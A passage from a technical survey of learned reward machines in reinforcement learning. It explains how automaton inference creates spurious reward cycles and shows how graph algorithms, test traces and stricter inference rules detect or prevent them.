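A false loop does not last long under this scheme if the agent's best plan follows it. Suppose the learner starts with the three traces used to infer the third machine, uses RPNI, and has a discount factor of 0.95. To keep the example short, the agent always follows its best plan, and each episode stops at the first wrong prediction. Each row of the table shows the machine that RPNI infers after the learner adds one more trace.

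| Trace just added | States | False loop | Next counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (three original traces) | 2 | c | k, c, c |
| k, c, c | 3 | k, c, c | k, c, c, k, c |
| k, c, c, k, c | 3 | c, c | k, c, c, c |
| k, c, c, c | 3 | k, k, c | k, c, k, k, c |
| k, c, k, k, c | 4 | k, c | k, c, k, c |
| k, c, k, c | 3 | none | none |

In every case the machine predicts a reward of 1 for the last event, but the room gives 0. The learner goes through five different loops before it reaches a machine whose defined entries are all correct. Each of the five failed episodes earns a total of 1, while k, c, d would have earned 6.

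A good agent would never record these pointless traces. This agent records them because the false loop leads it to expect a reward, and the traces are evidence against the loop.

The correction stops early if the agent is less patient. With γ = 0.9, the best plan after the first counterexample is already k, c, d. That plan earns the rewards the machine predicts, so the agent has no reason to test the remaining k, c, c loop. Only random exploration would reveal it.

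Errors that make a sequence look worse than it is, such as the fourth machine's low total for k, c, c, d, are also harder to correct, because an agent seeking reward won't choose to try that sequence.

### Damage before the correction

JIRP uses the real reward only to update the Q-values of the agent's current machine state. In the same step, it updates the Q-values of every other machine state using the hypothesis machine's rewards, as in the counterfactual experience described earlier.

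Suppose an agent with the third machine tries the chest without the key. It receives 0, and the value of c in the starting state stays low. But the same step raises the value of c in state 2, where the machine gives a reward of 1 and stays in that state. If the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and each update sets the value to its target, seven failed attempts raise the value of c in state 2 to 5.2, which is more than the 5 for leaving. So the agent prefers the false loop to the door before it has picked up the key.

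JIRP discards the inflated Q-values once it infers a machine without the loop. The basic version resets all Q-values whenever it infers a new machine. A faster version keeps a state's values only if the new machine has an equivalent state, meaning one that gives the same rewards for every label sequence. A state that could reach the old loop has no equivalent in a machine without that loop.

The faster version also waits longer before replacing a machine, because it collects counterexamples and runs the inference only once every 30 or 100 episodes. In one set of experiments, an episode could last 1,000 steps and inference ran every 30 episodes, so a faulty machine could guide the agent for up to 30,000 of the roughly 150,000 training steps.

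### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if it always infers a minimal machine and the episodes have at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps. Here |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent picks every action with some minimum probability, so it eventually produces every possible label sequence that fits into an episode.
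2. Each new machine fits all the stored counterexamples, including the one that refuted its predecessor. No machine therefore comes back.
3. The true machine also fits the counterexamples, so a minimal machine never has more states than the true one. Only finitely many machines are that small, and the replacements must end.
4. If the last machine still gave a wrong reward for some possible sequence, it would also give one for a sequence short enough to fit into an episode. The agent would eventually produce that sequence, and JIRP would replace the machine again.

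If we treat the room as having a single environment state, as before, the bound is 2² × 4 − 1 = 15 steps. The bound grows very quickly because the proof covers every set of positions the agent might occupy after a given label sequence. For a 9-by-12 grid and a three-state machine, it is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. The experiments on such a grid used episodes of 1,000 steps, so the theorem does not explain their success.

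The guarantee also fails when RPNI does the inference, as Xu and colleagues state. The run in the table shows what goes wrong in step 3. After the trace k, c, k, k, c, RPNI produces a machine with four states instead of the correct three. It first merges the node after k, c, k with the state "key in hand", which nothing in the data forbids. That wrong merge then blocks the correct merge for the node after k, c, c, so that node has to become a separate state. Without a limit on the number of states, the argument no longer shows that the replacements must end.

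### Experiments with real rewards

All the JIRP experiments nevertheless used RPNI. In the first, a car had to drive across a residential area and obey the right-of-way rules. It had to stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection when on an ordinary road, and was not allowed to stop at intersections when on a priority road. It received a reward of 1 on arrival if it had broken no rules.

The office tasks involved fetching coffee or mail and visiting the office or the front desk. The Minecraft tasks involved collecting materials and using tools, for example to make a bow. In both, the agent slipped sideways to each neighbouring cell with 5% probability.

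| Scenario | Longest episode | JIRP reached the optimum within | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 steps | 100,000 steps | Near zero after up to 2 million steps |
| Office (four tasks) | 1,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum after 200,000 |
| Minecraft (four tasks) | 400 steps | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum after 600,000 |

The other two methods were hierarchical reinforcement learning, which trains separate controllers for the subtasks, and Q-learning with a yes-or-no flag for each label that records whether it has occurred. The flags do not record order, so in the room the sequences k, c and c, k would set the same flags, although the chest is open after one and shut after the other.

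Four of the eight office and Minecraft tasks require the agent to visit the same place or collect the same material twice. Making a bow, for example, means going to the workbench, getting wood, returning to the workbench and then using the factory. Merging can easily collapse the two visits into one state. Since the environment supplied the rewards, the good final scores show that any false cycles left in the last machines did not lead the agent away from the best policy, but they don't show how many cycles appeared and disappeared during training. In the car task, the final machine in one typical run differed from the true machine but gave the same reward for every sequence the car could produce.

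Gaon and Brafman look more closely at wrong automata during learning. Their algorithm runs a batch of trials, passes the stored traces to EDSM and uses the resulting automaton as memory in the next batch. It learns one automaton for each type of reward, and the automaton's accepting states mark the histories that earn that reward.

The slot-machine experiments used four reward rules: four pulls of arm 1 and then arm 3, the same sequence with a three-step delay, two pulls of arm 3 followed by arm 2, and a combination of two rules. Each test ran for 4 million steps, in episodes of 20. EDSM eventually found the correct automaton, but often after first producing others that had too many states or did not capture the reward rule. The average reward was lower until it found the correct one.

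The robot task with the stains and fruits was a harder test. The robot's moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time, and its other actions failed 40% of the time. Each move and each impossible action reduced the reward by 1. The experiments ran for 25 million steps, with 11 runs per setting.

| Rewarded behaviour | Q-learning with EDSM | R-max with EDSM |
|---|---|---|
| Each fruit picked after cleaning | Beat Q-learning with the correct automaton | Good policy after about 8 million steps |
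| First such fruit, three steps later | Best policy after about 3 million steps | Gradual progress toward the best policy |
| Fruit picked after two moves right | Stuck with one reward | Stuck with one reward |
| Each fruit after cleaning, and fruit after two moves right | Stuck with one reward | Two rewards, but not the best policy |

In the first row, an incorrect automaton helped. It partly encoded where the objects lay on that particular grid, which the correct automaton did not. When the environment supplies the rewards, the automaton serves only as memory, so even an incorrect one can sometimes be useful.

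The R-max version is more exposed to false rewards because it plans with a model of the environment, and the automaton supplies the history-dependent rewards in that model. A false cycle therefore enters the plan and can stay there until EDSM produces a new automaton, even though the robot never receives the reward. The discount factor in these tests was 0.999999, so delay barely reduced the value of a reward. The predicted reward for a lap of the false cycle only had to slightly exceed the penalties for its moves for repeating the cycle to look better than finishing.

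Neither study counts spurious cycles. Xu and colleagues publish reward curves and drawings of the final machines, and Gaon and Brafman publish average rewards. The curves look the same whether a robot stuck with one reward was following a false cycle or had never come across the other reward.

### Why noise weakens the correction

So far, one wrong prediction has been enough to refute a machine, but this works only if rewards are exact. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2022) extends the method to noisy rewards. In its machines, each transition draws its reward from a probability distribution. The learner is given a limit ε on the size of the noise, and a machine fits a trace if every recorded reward is within ε of the expected value for its transition.

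When a trace doesn't fit, the learner first tries to shift the expected values without changing the states, and it infers a new structure only if no shift works. This tolerance makes false loops harder to remove. Suppose every reward in the room carries a random error spread evenly between −ε and ε. The third machine has a single expected value for the first and second openings of the chest, whose rewards really average 1 and 0. One value can fit both observed rewards unless they differ by more than 2ε.

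| Noise limit ε | Chance that one repeat rules out the loop |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 12.5% |

More laps eventually produce two rewards that are too far apart. Corazza and colleagues' convergence proof therefore assumes that the noise in one reward cannot completely hide another reward with a different average. They give an example that violates this assumption, with one reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another between 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5 and 0.15, but every possible value of either reward is within 0.5 of 0.5, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.5 could confuse the two forever.

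Requiring exact matches fails when rewards are noisy, because it separates histories that belong together. The same sequence can earn different rewards on two occasions, and no ordinary reward machine fits both. Corazza and colleagues ran JIRP on a noisy task in which the agent had to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market. JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time, while the tolerant method found the best policy. Without noise, the two methods performed equally well.

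### Machines that supply the reward themselves

If the reward comes from the machine, the agent receives exactly what the machine predicts on the second lap and every later one, so repeating the loop never produces a mismatch. Whether the learner can detect the error depends on what other information it gets from the environment.

In one version of ISA, a method that infers an automaton of subgoals, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues take the reward for Q-learning from the automaton, which gives 1 on entering its accepting state and 0 otherwise. But the environment separately signals whether the episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal. If the automaton accepts before the agent reaches the goal, ISA treats the trace as a counterexample, so a prerequisite skip such as k, d would fail at the first attempt. A reward cycle cannot arise in this version because the only reward comes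 at the end of the episode.

Methods that learn from demonstrations usually have no such signal. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) infers an automaton from only one or two demonstrations. Its method, DISS, fills in the missing failures with guesses. It looks for a path that the current automaton accepts but that the expert, surprisingly, did not take, then marks that path as a failure and infers a new automaton.

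The researchers tested DISS on an 8×8 grid where the agent had to avoid lava and reach a charging tile, visiting a drying tile first if it got wet. In one demonstration, the wind pushed the agent into the water and it detoured to dry off. DISS labelled the direct route to the charger as a failure, which was enough to recover the drying rule. When the researchers gave DISS the rules about the lava and the charger in advance, it found a likely automaton in fewer than six rounds.

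The planner in DISS gives a fixed value to a complete path that satisfies the automaton and nothing to any other. Extra laps earn nothing, so the danger is that the agent skips a prerequisite. The learned automata differed from the true one where the demonstrations could not distinguish them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that if the task is to avoid a certain type of tile and the grid contains none, no demonstration there can teach that rule. An agent that used the learned automaton in another grid would cross such tiles without penalty.

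A similar risk applies to any machine reused in a new environment. For example, the machine from the gated version of the room omits the key, so in the original room it assigns c, d a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and k, c, d only 4.95. An agent that learns from the machine's rewards will try the locked chest, leave, and never discover that it earned nothing. If the agent used the room's own rewards, one episode would be enough to show that the machine is wrong.

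HiPO is the closest published case to using RPNI and never correcting the resulting automaton. In *Hybrid Offline Passive Grammatical Inference and Online Planning for Non-Markovian Tasks*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues apply RPNI once to a fixed set of successful and failed runs. An agent then uses Q-learning over pairs of environment state and automaton state. The automaton stays the same whatever the agent experiences.

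The paper defines the reward as 1 for a trace that the automaton accepts, but it also describes the reward as something the environment gives, and does not settle which of the two the agent receives during training. This makes a large difference if the automaton is wrong:

- If the automaton supplies the reward, a false acceptance earns as much as a real one. If the episode continues afterwards, a loop through an accepting state could earn it again.
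- If the environment supplies the reward, the agent gets nothing for the false acceptance, but it has to work with faulty memory for good. With the third machine's memory, for example, it could never reliably follow the intended plan.

Alinejad and colleagues tested HiPO on an office grid with three items to collect in order and a 15×15 Minecraft grid with four. HiPO earned more reward per unit of time than JIRP and two methods that query the environment about particular traces. If the automaton supplied the reward in these tests, the curves would rise in the same way for real and false successes, so they could not reveal an error in the automaton.

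Some of the most recent methods use no reward data. Shehab and colleagues (2026) infer a reward machine from an expert's behaviour and the environment's raw states, and they suggest using such machines to produce robot policies. The machine would then be the only source of reward. Their guarantee for long enough sequences offers some protection, since a loop that made endless repetition the best plan would not explain the expert's behaviour. The protection is weaker when the sequences are too short, and it doesn't extend to other environments.

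Parac and colleagues also define the agent's reward as a function of the machine's transitions. Their learner can replace the machine when a new trace does not fit it, so the machine that supplies the reward is checked from outside, as in ISA.

### Bonuses for progress

A machine can also add bonuses for progress to the environment's reward. The agent really receives these bonuses, so a badly designed one can make a harmless loop profitable.

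Take the fourth machine, whose false loop is k, c, c, and let the room supply the ordinary rewards. Suppose a designer adds a bonus b each time the machine enters state 3, "chest open". After opening the chest, the agent can leave for 5 or go round again with c, k, c. The room gives nothing for that lap, but the bonus arrives on its third step. Another lap is worthwhile if

γ²b > 5(1 − γ³).

The bonus has to exceed about 1.67 when γ = 0.9, but only about 0.15 when γ = 0.99. The room's zero rewards would still contradict the machine's predictions, but only a learner that compares the two would detect the mismatch.

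The bonuses in one version of ISA avoid this problem because they depend on differences in potential. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define the potential of an automaton state u as

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, u_A),

where |U| is the number of states and d the distance to the accepting state u_A. With these potentials in the shaping formula, moving closer to success usually earns a bonus, moving away costs something, and going round a loop gains nothing.

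They measured the distance in two ways, by the shortest path or by the longest path without a repeated state. The choice matters in the coffee task because the coffee and the office sometimes share a location, so the shortest path takes one transition and the longest takes two. On a grid where the locations are separate, the agent has to get the coffee first. With γ = 0.99, the shortest-path version gives −0.03 for that step, and the longest-path version gives 0.97. Agents learned faster with the longest path on the coffee task and on the task with both coffee and mail.

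ISA's formula does not quite meet the shaping theorem's conditions for tasks that end, because it gives the accepting state a potential of |U| instead of 0. The failure state has no path to success, so its distance is infinite, and the software replaces that with a large number such as one million. Taken literally, this adds a large penalty for failure that the original task does not have. The fastest route is still the best if the agent can reach the goal safely, but if every route carries a small risk of failure, the penalty could make it better not to try. This would distort the task but would not create a reward cycle.

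ISA also has a hierarchical version, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal and gives it a reward of 1 for reaching that subgoal. A variant with more guidance also subtracts 250 for a failed ending, if episodes may last 250 steps, and 0.01 for any other step that doesn't reach the subgoal. These rewards are not differences in potential, and the hierarchical version is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Still, the rewards are unlikely to make a cycle attractive, because reaching the subgoal ends that policy's task and a higher-level controller chooses the next subgoal using only the environment's rewards.

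In *DeepSynth*, Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of obstacles to fetch a key and then open a door. The game gives 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, but nothing before the key. The method infers an automaton from the order in which the player touches objects, and a separate neural network learns to act in each automaton state.

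The agent earns a bonus only the first time it touches each type of object in an episode, though the list of touched objects resets when the player loses a life. A false loop in the automaton cannot produce a second bonus, because the bonus doesn't depend on the automaton's transitions.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also present a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof fails. They give a state a positive potential if its object is new and 0 otherwise. Touching the object makes it old, so the potential is positive when the agent arrives and 0 when it leaves. The later deduction that should cancel the bonus therefore never happens.

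If the room also contains a lamp that does nothing, a bonus b for the first occurrence of each label can lead the agent to make a pointless detour. With γ = 0.9, k, c, d earns 4.95 + 2.71b. Touching the lamp just before leaving earns 4.545 + 3.439b, which is more if b is greater than about 0.56. The agent makes this detour only once, but the same bonus given on every lap of a loop could keep it in the room forever.

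DeepSynth learned to reach the door. A version without the bonus never scored, nor did earlier methods that infer reward machines. One competing method took 2 million steps to find the door, and two others took 100 million and 200 million.

None of these other studies counts spurious cycles either. The closest is Hasanbeig and colleagues' comparison of automaton sizes on 22 test tasks. The inferred automaton had as many states as the true task in 17 of them and more in the other five, so there is no sign that the method merged too much. But an automaton with the right number of states can still contain a false loop, as the fourth machine shows.

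## Finding spurious cycles in a learned machine

A learned reward machine is usually small enough to check completely before an agent trains on it. Standard graph algorithms either find a loop with a positive total reward or prove that there is none. Deciding whether the real task also rewards such a loop requires further evidence from the recorded traces or a new test.

### The machine as a graph

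Each state becomes a node, and each transition becomes an arrow weighted by its reward. The third machine, inferred from three correct traces, has three nodes and five arrows.

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | c | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | d | end | 0 |
| 2 | c | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | d | end | 5 |

The graph should include any filler transitions the agent will use. For example, if the extra state that RPNI-RM adds gave a reward of 1, it would itself be a reward cycle.

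The check first splits the graph into strongly connected components, the largest groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. This takes linear time. *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) notes that every cycle lies inside a single component. In the third machine, each node is its own component, so the only cycles are the two arrows that return to the node they start from. In the fourth machine, states 1, 2 and 3 form one component.

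If no reward is negative, the check can stop here. A transition with a positive reward is on a reward cycle exactly when both its ends are in the same component, because a path then leads back to its start without losing reward. In the third machine, c in state 2 meets this condition. The transition that gives 5 for leaving does not, because no path leads back from the end.

### Adding up the rewards

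When some rewards are negative, the check has to use the total reward around each cycle. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight from a start node to every other node, and it allows negative weights. If each weight is a negated reward, a cycle with a positive total reward has a negative total weight. Each lap then lowers the path's total weight, so no lowest-weight path exists.

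The algorithm goes through all the arrows repeatedly and lowers a node's cost whenever it finds a cheaper route. A route that visits no node twice has at most |V| − 1 arrows, where |V| is the number of nodes, so |V| − 1 rounds are enough if there is no negative cycle. If one more round still lowers a cost, there is such a cycle. For the third machine, with the arrows in the order listed above, the costs are:

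| Round | State 1 | State 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −7 |
| extra | 0 | −3 | −8 |

The extra round lowers the cost of state 2 through arrow c, which leads from state 2 back to itself, and this identifies the loop. On the true machine, the costs settle at −1 for the open chest and −6 for the end. The search begins at the start state, so it reports only cycles reachable from that state.

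*A Survey of Shortest-Path Algorithms* (2017) gives the running time as O(|V|·|E|), where |V| is the number of states and |E| is the number of arrows. A machine with 100 states and 10 labels has at most 1,000 arrows, so the check needs about 100,000 updates, which is negligible compared with the computation for training.

The test ignores discounting, so it can miss a loop whose reward comes before its penalty. Rewards of 1 and then −1.05 add up to −0.05, but at γ = 0.9 their discounted sum is 1 − 0.945 = 0.055.

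### The loop with the highest average

Karp's algorithm finds the highest average reward per step of any cycle. *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* (2013) treats this as the same problem as planning for the best long-run average reward when each action's result is certain. An extremely patient agent would therefore settle into the cycle that Karp's algorithm finds.

Within a component of n nodes, pick any starting node and let D_l(v) be the highest total reward over routes of exactly l arrows from there to v. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) states the result in this form:

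λ = max over v of min over 0 ≤ l < n of (D_n(v) − D_l(v)) / (n − l)

Combinations with no route are left out. For state 2 of the third machine, n = 1 and λ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The fourth machine is a better illustration because its loop k, c, c passes through three states:

| Arrows used | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
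| Smallest ratio | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The largest of the three ratios is 1/3, which is right for a loop that gives 1 every three steps.

The running time is again O(|V|·|E|). Recovering the cycle itself needs care. According to *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026), Karp's argument for that step was wrong, and nobody noticed for four decades. The error does not affect the formula, and a program can easily check that the cycle it returns has the right average.

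We only need to check simple cycles, which visit no node twice, because *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if some cycle is optimal, a simple cycle does equally well. But Karp's algorithm returns only one cycle, so it can miss a spurious cycle when a cycle that belongs to the task has a higher average reward. Listing every simple cycle avoids this, though large machines can have a huge number of them.

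Some software already computes values that would reveal a loop. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the value of each machine state by planning on the machine alone, and use these values to design shaping bonuses. With γ = 0.9, this gives 10 for state 2 of the third machine, while no state of the true machine is worth more than 5.5. Parac and Ardon do a similar calculation but recommend a lower discount factor than the agent's, because one machine transition can take many steps in the environment. At 0.7, the value of state 2 drops to 5, which is the reward for leaving, so the value no longer reveals the loop.

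For machines written by language models, Creus Castanyer and colleagues use a second prompt that asks a model to make sure the reward sizes do not allow reward hacking. This prompt covers more than loops, but for loops the graph algorithms are exact.

### Cycles the environment does not allow

A loop in the machine matters only if the agent can follow it. The same algorithms can check this on a graph whose nodes are pairs (s, u) of environment state and machine state, with an arrow for every step the environment allows. A cycle in this graph returns both s and u to their starting values. The patrol task with 16 environment states and four machine states has 64 pairs, so the check still takes little compute.

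The room provides an example if we restore a merge that the earlier runs left out. RPNI merges the leaf after d with the start state, so in the third machine d leads from state 2 back to state 1 with a reward of 5. The loop k, d then gives 5 every two steps, an average of 2.5, so Karp's algorithm returns it instead of the loop on c. In the graph of pairs, however, d takes the agent outside, where the episode ends and no arrows leave, so the loop k, d disappears and the loop on c remains.

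Suppose someone reuses the machine in a second room, where the door brings the agent back inside and the episode continues. The agent can keep repeating k, d, and the machine gives a reward of 5 each time even though the chest is still shut. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) defines the combined process so that an episode ends when either the environment or the machine reaches a terminal state. If only the environment can end the episode, a change of environment can make a loop possible in an unchanged machine, so each new environment needs its own check on pairs.

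Random environments complicate the result because an arrow shows only that a step can happen, not that the agent can make it happen reliably. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) takes the probabilities into account, using the program Storm to find the best long-run average reward over the pairs. It assumes that the learner knows those probabilities.

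### Counting laps in the traces

For one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues generated random reward machines in which each backward transition has a penalty larger than the reward the agent can collect on the way forward again. Every cycle therefore has a negative total reward, so any cycle with positive total reward in a machine inferred from such a task must be spurious.

Other tasks reward every lap. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks, a simulated running robot earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and has 1,000 steps to complete as many as it can. The graph algorithms would also correctly flag this loop as a reward cycle.

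The recorded traces can help tell the two apart. A cycle is supported if at least one trace, when run through the machine, goes round it twice in a row and earns the predicted rewards both times. In the third machine, the trace k, c, d uses the loop on c once and the other two traces never use it, so the loop is unsupported.

If a trace completes a loop only once, that is not evidence that the loop is real, because merging can turn a path that a trace followed only once into a loop. Merging can also create a loop that no trace completes even once. In the earlier example, two merges created such a loop from the traces k, c, d and c, k, d.

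An unsupported cycle can still be real. In a treasure-hunting task from Rens and colleagues, the agent finds a map, hires a guide, collects treasure and sells it, for rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. It can then repeat the last three steps. A trace that stops at the first sale provides no support for that loop. The running robot has the same problem early in training, but its best policies averaged nine laps per episode, which is enough to support its cycle.

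An agent that earns a reward on two laps of a cycle might earn nothing on the third, for example if a chest holds exactly two coins. If the true machine has at most n states and the rewards are exact, n correct laps in a row prove that all later laps will be correct too. Counting the true machine's state before the first lap and after each of the n laps gives n + 1 states, so at least two of them must be the same. Once a state recurs, the true machine repeats laps that the agent has already checked.

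### Test traces

An unsupported cycle should be tested with a new trace that takes the shortest route to the cycle, goes round it twice, and stops at the last event for which the machine predicts a reward. For the third machine, this trace is k, c, c. The machine predicts rewards of 0, 1, 1, but the room gives 0, 1, 0, so one three-event episode disproves the cycle.

Adding that trace produces the fourth machine, which has its own false loop, so the check has to run again. If each round tests the loop with the highest average, RPNI reaches a machine without a false loop after the same five traces that corrected the patient agent earlier. The graph check works for any discount factor, unlike that correction.

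When actions have uncertain results, the agent may need several attempts to produce a chosen trace. Rens and colleagues compute either the strategy most likely to produce it or the one that needs the fewest steps on average, counting restarts. If one attempt succeeds with probability α, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For example, if each event in the trace k, c, c works 90% of the time, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.729, and at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 0.98.

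If running the trace is expensive or dangerous, a person who knows the task can say what reward it would earn. In *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008) asked the future users of a software system questions like this.

Shehab and colleagues' active method, which picks tests that split the remaining candidate machines, also worked on a patrol task with 1,152 candidates. With the better of two settings, only renamed copies of the true machine remained by depth 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Randomly chosen comparisons still left 378 candidates on average.

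### Comparing the best possible return with the best observed

Another warning sign is a machine that allows far more reward than anyone has ever earned. Let B_h(u) be the highest undiscounted total from state u in at most h steps, with B_0(u) = 0 and a value of 0 at the end. If no reward is negative, then

B_h(u) = max over ℓ of [σ(u, ℓ) + B_{h−1}(δ(u, ℓ))].

The next table compares this limit from the start state with the highest total any recorded trace reached in the same number of steps.

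| Steps | Highest observed | Third machine | Fourth machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 6 | 23 | 11 |

Both machines look correct at three steps, the length of the successful trace. The gap appears at longer horizons, and in the third machine it grows by 1 per step, which is the average that Karp's algorithm found. Without a reward cycle, the limit stops growing once the horizon reaches the number of nodes.

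A gap does not prove that the machine is wrong. The agent may not have found the best plan yet, and if the task rewards every lap, the limit should keep growing. The comparison is most useful when the traces include long, competent runs, or when an expert can say that nobody could earn more than 6.

Rens and colleagues instead use an expert's figure as a lower bound. The expert states an average reward that a good agent should be able to reach, and the learner rejects any machine whose best plan falls short of it. This check does not catch false rewards, because they raise the average a machine predicts. If restarting takes one step and has a reward of 0, repeating k, d and a restart in the third machine yields 5 every three steps, or about 1.67 per step. The best true average is 6 every four steps, or 1.5 per step, so the third machine passes the check.

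### Skipped prerequisites

The cycle check misses skipped prerequisites that involve no loop. For example, the machine from the gated room has no reward cycle but still gives false rewards for c, d in the original room.

These errors need their own test traces. Each transition with a positive reward gets a test that takes the shortest route to it and then runs the rewarded event, unless a recorded trace already contains that sequence. The third machine has two such transitions. The trace k, c is already in the data, but k, d is not, and running it earns 0 instead of the predicted 5. The return comparison also shows this error, but only at two steps, where the machine allows 5 and the best trace has earned 1.

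This test can miss a skip along a longer route if the shortest route is correct. Rens and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests can find every error if the learner knows a limit on the number of states. They use a weaker test, in which the agent acts at random until a prediction fails. In the room, a random episode has a three in eight chance of contradicting the third machine, if taking the key again leaves the machine's state unchanged. The same search could take far longer in a large environment.

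## Preventing spurious cycles during inference

Stricter inference rules can stop false loops from forming, whereas graph checks and test traces find them after inference has created them. Each rule also risks blocking merges that let a machine generalise, because these often look just like the merges that create false loops.

The third sample is a good test of these rules. It has three traces: k, c, d with rewards 0, 1, 5; c with reward 0; and d with reward 0. RPNI merges node k with node kc, and the resulting machine gives a reward of 1 for every further c and 5 for leaving with the chest shut.

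### Forbidding cycles

The simplest rule is to allow no cycles. ISA, the method that infers automata of subgoals, has this as an option. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use it to make the search smaller, since many tasks never return to an earlier stage. They express it as three logical rules:

1. If an edge leads from state X to state Y, there is a path from X to Y.
2. If an edge leads from X to Z and there is a path from Z to Y, there is a path from X to Y.
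3. No two states may have paths to each other.

These rules cover only edges between different states. An ISA automaton has no explicit self-loops. It stays in its current state when no outgoing edge matches, and staying never gives a reward. A reward machine, however, can attach a reward to a self-loop. The false loop on c in the third machine is a self-loop, so it breaks none of the three rules. A reward machine therefore needs a fourth rule that forbids positive rewards on self-loops.

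With all four rules, RPNI gets the third sample right. Node kc cannot join the root, because d gives a reward of 5 at one and 0 at the other. It cannot join node k either, because c would become a self-loop with a reward of 1, so it becomes a third state. The rules also correct the result for the fourth sample, which adds the trace k, c, c. Merging the new leaf with either of the first two states would close a loop, so only the correct merge is left. The rules still allow the true machine, since its only loops are self-loops with a reward of 0.

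The inferred machine can still reward a sequence that skips a prerequisite. Given only the trace k, c, d, RPNI merges node k with the root, because a self-loop on k with a reward of 0 is legal. The machine then gives a total reward of 6 for the sequence c, d, even though that sequence earns nothing in the room.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured the effect of the acyclicity rules on three office tasks that need no cycles. The table gives the average number of stored examples and the average total inference time.

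| Task | Examples, no cycles | Examples, cycles allowed | Seconds, no cycles | Seconds, cycles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | 8.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Coffee and mail to office | 29.0 | 33.8 | 18.9 | 774.7 |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | 54.9 | 81.0 | 163.2 | 1,961.7 |

They attribute the increases to the larger search space, and the extra examples to the need to rule out automata with cycles. The times are imprecise, with a standard error of 1,124 seconds on the largest, but the last task needed about 26 more examples when cycles were possible, which suggests how many examples the rules make unnecessary.

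The researchers then changed the office so that an agent that steps on a decoration drops its coffee and has to fetch another. With cycles forbidden, ISA found an automaton in only 10 of 20 runs for the coffee task and 2 of 20 for coffee and mail. With cycles allowed, inference took an average of 0.6 seconds for the coffee task and 312 seconds for coffee and mail. An automaton without cycles needs new states for every dropped coffee, so its size depends on the most drops in any recorded episode.

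### States that are sets of sub-goals

Another approach is to define the states so that repetition is impossible. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, infer a robot's task from demonstrations without rewards:

1. A clustering algorithm finds object positions that occur often in the demonstrations. These become the sub-goals, such as a red block in its place at the base of a tower.
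2. The method rewrites each demonstration as a sequence of completed sub-goals, listing each sub-goal only once.
3. It creates one state for each set of completed sub-goals that occurs.

Because each state is the set of sub-goals completed so far, two people who place the red and yellow blocks in different orders reach the same state. Every transition adds a sub-goal to the set, so no path can return to an earlier state.

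In the room, suitable sub-goals would be holding the key, having the chest open and being outside. The trace k, c, d then gives the correct chain of four states, whereas RPNI reduced the same trace to a single state. A second c changes nothing, because the open chest is already in the set.

This works only if the sub-goal is an open chest, not an attempt to open it. If every c counted, the sequences (k, c) and (c, k) would lead to the same set, even though leaving gives a reward of 5 after the first and 0 after the second.

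In tests with 3 to 12 sub-goals, the inference time of Baert and colleagues' method grew linearly with the number of sub-goals. They also tried Heule and Verwer's SAT-based search, which timed out on tasks with more than three sub-goals. From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, their method learned an automaton that allowed six orders of completing the task. The robot could then switch to another order when the yellow block went missing.

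The drawback is that no sub-goal can occur twice, so the method cannot handle a patrol that visits the same rooms repeatedly. If a task involves moving a block away and later putting it back in the same place, the method drops the second placement. One test task reused its blocks but built the second stack in a new location, so every placement was a new sub-goal.

### Protecting the end of the task

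A milder rule makes final states absorbing, meaning the machine never leaves them. ISA has two such states, one for success and one for failure. In the room, an absorbing end state stops RPNI from merging the leaf after d with the start. That merge let the third machine repeat k, d for a reward of 5 every two steps.

The rule adds little overhead, but it requires data showing whether each trace ended or the recording merely stopped. Its benefit is also small, because the episode is still going on at nodes k and kc, so they can still merge and produce the false loop on c. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that reward machines need no explicit final states and can therefore represent tasks that never end. A learner that requires an end state loses this ability.

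### Requiring evidence for a merge

The scores that Lang and colleagues use only rank the merges. A stricter rule would require at least one matching pair of rewards.

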